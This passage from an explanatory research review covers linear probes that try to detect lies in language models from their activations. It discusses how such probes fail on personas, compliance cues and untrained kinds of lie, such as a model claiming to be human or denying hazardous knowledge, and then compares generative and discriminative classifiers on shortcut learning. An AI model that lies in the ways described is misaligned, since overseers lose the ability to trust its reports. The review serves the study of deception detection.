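- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but does not tell the model to say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt requires an answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

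The table shows how well selected probes on Llama 3.3 70B rank true answers above false ones, measured by AUC as it was for the X-ray classifiers.

| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
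| DolusChat, paired true and false replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Plain true and false statements in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same statements plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first two probes look useful with the original prompts but score below chance when both answers follow the same prompt. Unfamiliar combinations of prompt and answer are unlikely to be the main reason, because the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 when the researchers put both answers after the assistant prompt instead.

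The DolusChat probe's compliance AUC of 0.032 means that it scored the wrong answer higher in about 97% of pairs, apparently because the wrong answer followed the formatting rule. In ordinary training data, truthful answers are usually also obedient, so training doesn't push a discriminative classifier to separate truthfulness from obedience.

The last row of the table is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, which uses forced-opposite questions. For example, the researchers tell the model always to answer "No", then ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. They insert both possible answers and label "Yes" as honest because it is correct. The honest answer therefore disobeys the instruction and is also unlikely, since the model gives the obedient answer more than 99% of the probability shared between the two. A version of the probe limited to the topics of the plain statements did just as well,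 so the improvement came from the new questions rather than the extra subject matter.

The perfect scores on the three cue tests are weak evidence that the probe is generally reliable, because the researchers designed the training data with those cues in mind. The persona test is more informative, since the training data contained no personas. On that test, the probe scored 0.900 for Gemma 3 and 0.988 for Gemma 4, two open models from Google. Its lowest score for a single persona was 0.693, for the wizard on Gemma 3.

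Other cues remain undiscovered. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three cue tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt, a failure that none of the three known cues explains. The study also covers only single exchanges, whereas models often drift into a persona over a long conversation.

### What a probe reads and what changes the output

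In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe whose AUC was 0.98 on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, even when the prompt told the model to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, to break one layer's activations down into 16,384 features, only some of which are active at a time.

They ranked these features first by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's weights, and then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in the feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

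Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of 16 features from the activations and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest effect on output by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
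| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score about three times as much as removing the shared features did, but changed only half as many answers. Removing a feature that is rarely active does little, even if it aligns closely with the probe. The features in the top row were selected with activity taken into account, and removing them had the largest effect on the answers. The probe's weights are therefore useful for finding what drives the output, but they are a poor guide on their own.

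Removing the whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so it does affect behaviour, but far less than an AUC of 0.98 might suggest. The interventions also did not make the model honest. In one test with 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%.

Tiwari and colleagues excluded logistic regression from these tests because its weights depended too much on the strength of regularisation used in training. Training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher as they varied this setting, but only about four of the 30 features with the largest weights under the strongest regularisation were also in the top 30 without regularisation. Two probes can therefore classify almost equally well while giving the largest weights to very different features. The study covers one model and one layer, so the percentages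 may not hold for others.

### Other kinds of lie

Probes can also fail on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared seven types of probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained the probes on data that included 1,000 examples from DolusChat and tested them on four kinds of lie from an existing benchmark. In each cell below, the first AUC is for a layer a fifth of the way through the network and the second is for a layer two thirds of the way through.

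| Lie | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim about itself, such as being human | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.62 / 0.44 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.44 / 0.50 |
| Wrong answers to questions on hazardous topics | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.62 / 0.31 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.19 |

The difference of means did no better than logistic regression overall, and it did much worse on the first kind of lie. A direction that has strong effects in an intervention does not necessarily detect lies better. More complicated probes, including one that used products of pairs of activations, did not consistently improve the results either.

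The training data mattered far more. Moustafa and colleagues also recorded activations after asking the model whether its last response had been deceptive. On these activations, a logistic probe trained on the general data averaged 0.41, while one trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half averaged 0.93. The activations therefore contained information that separated lies from honest answers in each set, but the probe trained on the general data did not use it. Some of the 0.93 may come from cues specific to each set.

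The scores of about 0.14 mean that the probes ranked lies as more honest than truthful answers in about 86% of pairs. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that safety training is involved. A model that denies having hazardous knowledge is also doing what its developers trained it to do. If the probes had learned to detect obedience instead of honesty, as many did in von Klinski and colleagues' tests, they would rate these lies as more honest. Nobody has yet tested whether this explains the scores.

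More varied training data is not enough to solve the problem. Moustafa and colleagues trained logistic probes on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions separately, and on the full mixture. The best training set depended on the test and the layer, but it was never the full mixture. They did not test the differences for statistical significance.

### Training data that separates lying from other cues

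A useful training set would contain true and false answers at every level of each cue that might stand in for honesty. If half of the obedient answers are true and half are false, obedience alone no longer predicts the label. The same principle applies to other cues:

- For topic, each subject needs both true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark drew the false countries in proportion to their frequency among the true ones, so that the word "China" did not indicate a true or a false statement.
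- For tone, the same true and false claims should appear in several styles, such as formal, hesitant and colloquial.
- For role-play, true and false answers should follow the same persona prompt, and ordinary assistant prompts should also come with both.
- For honest mistakes, the data should include only questions that the model reliably answers correctly when it has no reason to lie.

Developers must also decide how to label role-play, because a probe trained to flag any false content should fail at detecting an intention to deceive, and vice versa. To flag any false content, they can label a persona's false claims as lies, as von Klinski and colleagues do. To detect an intention to deceive, they need to label openly fictional falsehoods as harmless and include deceptive answers given both in and out of character.

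Balancing a cue across the labels stops it from predicting the label on its own, but logistic regression may still give it weight to cancel noise, as it did with x₂. A probe trained on balanced data therefore needs testing on data where the relationships among the cues have changed too.

Probes transfer well across some changes. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons of numbers, and in the two larger LLaMA-2 models these were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) measured the effects of several changes separately. They had a language model rewrite 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, as textbook prose, patients' language, clinical notes and casual internet writing. They then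 trained probes on four small language models to recognise correct answers in the textbook versions.

| Change from the training data | Average drop in AUC |
|---|---|
| Different medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Different writing style | 0.10 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Questions from MedMCQA, an Indian exam collection | 0.21 |

The probes worked well on new specialties and fairly well on new styles, but their performance dropped more on a second exam collection in the same field. Differences in question format did not explain this drop, so the probes probably relied partly on features of the original collection. The difference of means again performed as well as logistic regression.

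These tests measured factual error, not lying. The probes did about as well as the simpler method of asking the language model whether the answer is correct and reading the probability it gives to "Yes". A probe is more useful when the model might answer that question falsely, but in the tests of lie detectors, transfer was also least reliable in that situation.

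## Diffusion and language models as classifiers: does modelling the input avoid shortcuts?

Balancing a probe's training data removes only the cues someone thought to balance. A generative classifier might not need anyone to identify the cues first. It learns P(x | y), the distribution of inputs within each class, so it still has more to learn after one feature separates the classes. Older generative classifiers were too weak for photographs and long texts, but current image and text generators can estimate P(x | y) well enough to classify them. Li and colleagues found that such classifiers rely less on shortcuts than discriminative ones, while Kasa and colleagues found the opposite for text.

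### How a generator classifies

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise. In training, a program adds random noise to a photograph, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the photograph's label. If x is the photograph and ε is the noise, the noisy picture is

xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where a is 1 for no noise and 0 for nothing but noise. Li and colleagues use the trained network to classify a photograph in four steps:

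1. Choose a noise level and a random noise pattern, and add the noise to the photograph.
2. Run the network once for each label, for example once with "landbird" and once with "waterbird", to get a prediction of the noise.
3. Compute the squared difference between each prediction and the noise that was really added.
4. Repeat with many noise patterns, average the errors for each label, and choose the label with the lowest average.

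The classifier uses the negative average error in place of log P(x | y). The correct label tends to lower the error because it gives the network information about what the noise has hidden. With the label "waterbird", the network can restore a smudged beak as a pelican's. But the label also helps it restore water, since most waterbirds in the training photographs are on water.

For text, Li and colleagues use an autoregressive classifier like the one that Kasa and colleagues tested. It scores the text after each label's token in turn, and the label with the highest score wins. The score is

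log P(x | y) = Σ log P(xᵢ | y, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

If the classes are equally common, the difference between two labels' scores is the log odds. If an insult in an online comment is five times as probable after "toxic" as after "not toxic", it adds ln 5 = 1.61 to the log odds of "toxic". If the name of a religious group is 1.5 times as probable after "toxic", it adds ln 1.5 = 0.41, although naming a group is not an insult.

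Modelling the input therefore doesn't remove a spurious feature from the score. It can help only if it improves estimates of how strongly each feature indicates the class, so that the core feature outweighs the spurious one when they conflict.

### Image generators that prefer shape to texture

Early evidence came from models that generate pictures from captions. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024) turned three of these models into classifiers using the prompt "A bad photo of a", followed by each class name. None of the three had been trained to classify images. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, while Parti generates a picture as a sequence of tokens.

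Some test pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. A classifier's shape bias is the share of its decisions that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. People averaged 96%. The table also gives accuracy on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs.

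| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% |
| Parti | 92% | 58% |
| ViT-22B, a very large discriminative model | 87% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 21% | 56% |
| ResNet-50, noise added in training | 57% | 57% |
| ResNet-50, noise added in training and testing | 78% | 43% |

The generators came closest to people in their preference for shape, but the large discriminative model was more accurate on the altered pictures.

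The noise in diffusion training probably accounts for part of the preference for shape, because it hides fine texture more than outlines. Adding diffusion-style noise to the images given to ResNet-50, a discriminative network, raised its shape bias from 21% to as much as 78%. But Parti, which isn't a diffusion model, had a shape bias of 92%, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

The training data may also matter. The three generators and the discriminative networks learned from different images, and they also differed in training time and model size. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* acknowledges that no single factor can explain their differences. Its results show that some generative classifiers rely mainly on shape, but not that learning P(x | y) causes them to do so.

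### Five benchmarks without pretrained classifiers

Li and colleagues removed most of this confound by training both kinds of classifier from scratch on the same data. They used five benchmarks. The spurious features in three of them are the background (Waterbirds), the person's gender (CelebA) and mentions of demographic groups (CivilComments). The fourth, Camelyon17, has images of tissue slides from three hospitals for training and from another hospital for testing. The fifth, FMoW, has satellite images, with a test set from a different period than the training set, and is scored on the region where the classifier does worst.

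The generative classifier was a diffusion model for images and a language model for comments. No method used group labels. Li and colleagues chose settings and stopping points by class-balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) on in-distribution validation data.

In the table, "shifted" means accuracy on the worst group, the new hospital or the worst region, depending on the benchmark. The alternatives are Just Train Twice, a related two-stage method called Learning from Failure, and balancing the classes.

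| Benchmark | Standard, in-distribution | Standard, shifted | Best alternative, shifted | Generative, in-distribution | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

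The generative classifier had the highest accuracy under distribution shift on all five benchmarks. Its lead was very large on Waterbirds and substantial on Camelyon17. On CelebA, balancing the classes brought a discriminative classifier to within half a point of the generative one.

On CivilComments, the generative classifier's average accuracy was almost 11 points lower than with standard training. About 89% of the comments are not toxic, so labelling every comment non-toxic would give a higher average accuracy than the generative classifier, but zero accuracy on the worst group. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed toxic comment is compared with a false alarm.

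Li and colleagues also plotted accuracy under distribution shift against in-distribution accuracy for many training runs. On Waterbirds and FMoW, generative and discriminative classifiers fell on the same line, so the generative classifier's advantage under shift was about what its higher in-distribution accuracy would predict. On CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon17, it did better under shift than discriminative classifiers with the same in-distribution accuracy, which is better evidence that it learned a different kind of solution. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on two more image collections, Living-17 and Entity-30.

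Training from scratch makes the comparison fairer, but developers rarely do it with so few photographs. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies of about 92% on Waterbirds for two established methods that start from a pretrained ResNet-50 and use group labels. The generative classifier's 79.4% is lower, but impressive for a method that needs no group labels.

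### Testing the explanations

Li and colleagues proposed that a generative classifier keeps learning after a discriminative classifier's gradient has vanished. The logistic loss flattens once a shortcut fits the majority, whereas a generative model can always make a training example more probable. They measured the gradient for each example on CivilComments, with toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. In the discriminative model, the majority's gradient quickly vanished, while the minority's started high and then decayed. In the generative model, the two groups had similar gradients, which grew slightly during training.

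The measurement confirms that the generative model's loss doesn't flatten, but it doesn't show that the remaining gradient helps the model learn the core feature. Most of that gradient comes from predicting the wording of the comments. Knowing which of two labels applies to a text of any length can lower its total loss by at most ln 2 = 0.69 on average. If a comment of 300 tokens has an average loss of 3 per token, its total loss is 900, so the label accounts for less than 0.1% of it. A language model can therefore become much better at predicting comments without becoming much better at telling toxic ones from harmless ones.

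Another possible explanation is that modelling text simply produces better features, as pretraining does. To test this, Li and colleagues moved the label's token from the beginning of the comment to the end. The model then learned P(x) from the words and P(y | x) from the label. They compared three objectives in the same network, with the same number of parameters:

| What the model learns | In-distribution | Worst group |
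|---|---|---|
| P(y \| x) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| P(x) and P(y \| x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| P(x \| y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Also learning P(x), the distribution of the text, made almost no difference, so the model had to learn how the text depends on the label. This is the best-controlled comparison in the paper, because the network stays the same. Discriminative baselines can also vary a lot. The encoder in the main comparison reached 53.3% on the worst group, nearly 18 points more than this network did with the same kind of objective.

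Model size does not explain the results. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest discriminative image network had 26 million, but larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17. On FMoW, only the first increase in size helped. On CivilComments, the discriminative encoder had 67 million parameters and the generative model 42 million. Making the generative classifier larger improved it on FMoW and CivilComments but lowered its accuracy at the new hospital in Camelyon17.

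The image classifier did have one pretrained part, a network that compressed pictures for the diffusion model and had been trained on other images. When Li and colleagues replaced this network with a simple method fitted to each benchmark's pictures, accuracy at Camelyon17's new hospital rose from 90.8% to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. They conclude that pretraining had no consistent effect across datasets. On Waterbirds, however, it seems to account for more than a third of the classifier's 47-point advantage over standard training.

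Developers can also look for shortcuts in a generative classifier by having it generate examples of each class. On CelebA, Li and colleagues generated a picture of a blond person from the same starting noise at several stages of training. Later versions of the model gave blond men a higher probability, which suggests it had come to link hair colour and gender less closely. This kind of model can classify well even if its pictures don't look good. At an early stage of training, the pictures had obvious flaws, but class-balanced accuracy was already 90%.

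### A core feature and a shortcut in Gaussian data

Li and colleagues compared linear discriminant analysis (LDA) with logistic regression on artificial data to find out when each kind of classifier does better. The core feature is Gaussian, with mean equal to the label y and standard deviation σ. The spurious feature equals By in 90% of examples and −By in the rest, where B sets its scale. About a thousand other features are pure noise.

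The features are independent within each class, so LDA with unlimited data gives each feature a weight equal to the difference between its class means divided by its within-class variance. For the core feature this is 2/σ². With B = 1, the spurious feature has means of 0.8 and −0.8 and a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so its weight is 1.6/0.36 = 4.44. The noise features get zero weight.

In a minority example, the spurious feature points to the wrong class. When y is +1, LDA classifies such an example correctly only if the core feature is larger than the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight.

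| Standard deviation of core feature | Core weight | Spurious weight | Ratio | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 88.9 | 4.44 | 0.05 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.6 | 5.56 | 4.44 | 0.80 | 99.9% | 63% |

LDA barely uses the shortcut when the core feature is consistent, but relies on it heavily when the core feature varies a lot. Li and colleagues describe this as a preference for features that are consistently predictive. This preference protects against shortcuts only if the core feature is more consistent than the shortcut.

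The same calculation for logistic regression shows that LDA's advantage can't come from its ideal solution. With unlimited data, logistic regression learns the true log odds, to which the spurious feature contributes ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. LDA gives it a contribution of 4.44 because it treats a two-valued feature as Gaussian. The ratio for logistic regression is therefore 0.025 when σ is 0.15 and 0.40 when σ is 0.6. In the noisier case, its minority accuracy would be 84%, against LDA's 63%. Generative and discriminative models would agree if both fitted the data perfectly, which LDA can't do here.

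LDA did better in the experiments because the samples were small. With σ at 0.15, LDA gave the spurious feature almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to stop giving it substantial weight. The core feature separated the classes almost perfectly, so unregularised logistic regression approached the maximum-margin classifier, which can fit the minority examples by memorising their noise. Memorising was easy because the noise features of a typical example had a combined length of about 19, compared with about 1 for the core feature. LDA estimates means and covariances and does not maximise a margin. When Li and colleagues raised σ to 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression both in-distribution and on the minority.

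They then fixed the number of training examples at 32 and the number of features at 1,024, and mapped which method performed best as the scale of the spurious feature and the amount of noise varied.

| Region of the map | Better in-distribution | Better on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Little noise | logistic regression | logistic regression |
| Moderate noise and a suitably strong shortcut | logistic regression | LDA |
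| Much noise | LDA | LDA |

The calculation explains the role of the shortcut's scale, B. If B triples, LDA's weight on the spurious feature falls to a third, so the feature's contribution to the score stays the same. With 32 examples this is only approximately true, because the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse and the formula needs a substitute for it. A maximum-margin classifier relies more on a feature with larger values, so a larger B harms logistic regression more. As σ increases, LDA gives more weight to both the spurious feature and the noise, as expected from the table of weights.

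Li and colleagues place Waterbirds and FMoW in the high-noise region, CelebA and CivilComments in the middle region, and Camelyon17 on the border between the two. They base these placements on which classifier won, since nobody knows how to measure B or the noise level in a collection of photographs. The map is therefore a plausible description of the benchmarks, but it doesn't yet let a developer predict which method will win on a new one.

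### The opposite result for text

In their 2026 workshop paper *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa and colleagues tested the claim with models of similar size and also on text. Their artificial data resembled those of Li and colleagues, with a spurious feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The discriminative model was a small network with 17,410 parameters. The generative model, MADE, had 18,440 parameters and predicted each feature from the label and the features before it. Kasa and colleagues trained both by gradient descent because they considered LDA's exact solution an unfair advantage.

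The discriminative network did better than MADE on average and on the worst group at every amount of data tested. As the number of noise features increased, MADE's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the discriminative network's fell only slightly. The ranking was the same for a pair of small transformers.

A test with real language used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to rewrite film reviews in Generation Z slang or Shakespearean English. In the most skewed training set, 90% of the positive reviews were in slang and 90% of the negative ones were Shakespearean. In the test set, style was unrelated to sentiment. GPT-2, used as a generative classifier, had almost zero accuracy on its worst group, while BERT, a discriminative encoder, reached about 27%. Both scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so both had learned the shortcut, but GPT-2 relied on it more. The ranking was the same for every model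 size and every strength of correlation.

Kasa and colleagues explain that a generative classifier must learn everything that goes with a label, including the spurious feature, and then gives a low probability to examples that lack that feature. This can't be the full explanation, because a discriminative classifier learns P(y | x), which contains the same correlation.

Double counting may explain the difference. Style affects almost every word of a review, and a language model with imperfect probabilities may count it again at each word. If each of 20 words wrongly added 0.3 to the log odds, style would contribute an extra 6, far more than the 2.20 that a 90% correlation justifies. This is an inference that Kasa and colleagues did not test.

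They also tested two kinds of hybrid from their earlier comparison: GPT-2 with the label after the text, and a masked language model. Both predict the label directly in a single pass. On CivilComments, the medium and large hybrids had better worst-group accuracy than both BERT and the generative classifier. With pretrained weights, the masked model again did better than BERT (50.0% against 44.8%), but the GPT-2 hybrid did worse (40.6%).

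The smallest generative model scored zero on its worst group in CivilComments, which Kasa and colleagues count as a complete failure. Its average accuracy of 88.6% and F1 score of 0.833 are exactly what a program would get by calling every comment harmless, and the smallest masked model had the same scores. Both models seem to have learned nothing that tells the classes apart, so the zero probably isn't the result of a shortcut.

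### Why the two studies disagree

On their artificial data, the studies disagree partly because they use different density models. MADE describes each feature by a single Gaussian, given the label and the earlier features. But within each class, the spurious feature in these data clusters around two opposite values, one for the majority and one for the minority, and a single Gaussian cannot represent both clusters. Since the features are independent within each class, even a perfectly trained MADE would end up with LDA's solution, which can give the shortcut up to about twice its proper weight. The generative transformer uses Gaussian outputs too. More data would not correct this, and Kasa and colleagues found that adding data didn't fully remove the problem. The two models in each pair were therefore similar in size but differed in what they could represent. This conclusion follows from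 the models' design, and neither paper draws it.

The amount of noise could also contribute. The main version of Kasa and colleagues' experiment had two noise features and the largest had 64, compared with about a thousand in the experiments on LDA. In Li and colleagues' map, discriminative classifiers have the advantage when there is little noise, which fits the main result. More noise should favour generative classifiers, but MADE got worse. A perfectly trained MADE would ignore noise features, so its decline probably comes from errors in estimating them.

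Neither explanation applies to CivilComments, where both papers used the same dataset and both used transformers that predict a probability for every possible token. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy. All of these models started from random weights.

| Classifier | Li and colleagues | Kasa and colleagues, 30 million parameters | Kasa and colleagues, 120 million parameters |
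|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder that predicts only the label | 90.6% / 53.3% | 91.7% / 43.3% | 91.9% / 42.2% |
| Generative, label before the text | 79.8% / 61.4% | 89.7% / 27.1% | 90.0% / 36.7% |
| Hybrid, label after the text | 91.7% / 35.4% | 91.6% / 52.9% | 92.1% / 54.0% |

In one study, the generative classifier has the best worst-group accuracy and the hybrid has the worst. In the other, their ranks are swapped. Model size is unlikely to explain this, because Li and colleagues used language models with 42 million parameters, which is between the two sizes that Kasa and colleagues tested.

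The generative results could differ between the two studies because the teams selected their models differently. Li and colleagues used class-balanced accuracy, and Kasa and colleagues used weighted F1, which gives more weight to the larger class. Suppose one version of a model recognises 50% of toxic comments and 97% of harmless ones, while another recognises 80% of each. If 11.4% of comments are toxic, the first has an average accuracy of 91.6% and a class-balanced accuracy of 73.5%, and the second scores 80% on both. Li and colleagues would choose the second version, and Kasa and colleagues would choose the first. The second would also have the better worst-group accuracy if the worst group consists of toxic comments. The generative classifiers in the two studies differ in this way, with an average accuracy of 79.8% for Li and colleagues and 90.0% for Kasa and colleagues.

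Differences in model selection do not explain the gap between the two studies' hybrids. Li and colleagues chose their hybrid by class-balanced accuracy, which should have helped it, yet its worst-group accuracy was almost 19 points lower than that of the larger hybrid tested by Kasa and colleagues. The cause may be details of training, or partly chance, since Kasa and colleagues trained each of their text models with only one random seed.

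The treatment of class frequencies can't explain the conflict either, because it appears to be the same in both papers. Bayes' rule multiplies P(x | y) by P(y), which on CivilComments would add ln(0.886/0.114) = 2.05 to the log odds of "not toxic". Kasa and colleagues leave out P(y) by assuming the classes are equally common. Li and colleagues include it in their general formula, but for text they describe simply choosing the label with the lowest loss.

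Leaving out the class prior may still distort the comparison within each study. A discriminative classifier learns from the data that toxic comments are rare, while a generative classifier without the prior doesn't account for this and should flag more comments. This lower threshold could explain part of the generative advantage that Li and colleagues report on CivilComments. Subtracting 2.05 from the discriminative classifier's log odds of "not toxic" would test this without retraining.

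Kasa and colleagues did not test images or diffusion models, so their results do not contradict the large improvements on Waterbirds and Camelyon17. In an earlier paper, they cite Emma Stanley and colleagues' study of synthetic brain images as further evidence that generative classifiers tend to avoid shortcuts. The evidence for this advantage is therefore better for images than for text.

### The cost of classifying this way

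For the benchmarks with two classes, Li and colleagues tested 100 noise patterns with each label, so classifying one picture took 200 passes through a network with 395 million parameters. A ResNet-50 has 26 million parameters and needs only one pass. For FMoW, which has more classes, they used 100 patterns per class and then 400 more for the five classes that looked most likely. They say that classification takes an impractical amount of computation, and Jaini and colleagues likewise say that their method does not produce a practical classifier. Training each diffusion model took only about three days on a single graphics card.

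Classifying text takes less computation because a language model needs only one pass per label. That is still two passes for detecting toxic comments, which has two labels, and 100 for a task with 100 categories. Running the passes in parallel, as Kasa and colleagues suggest, saves time but doesn't reduce the computation. The hybrids need one pass regardless of the number of labels.
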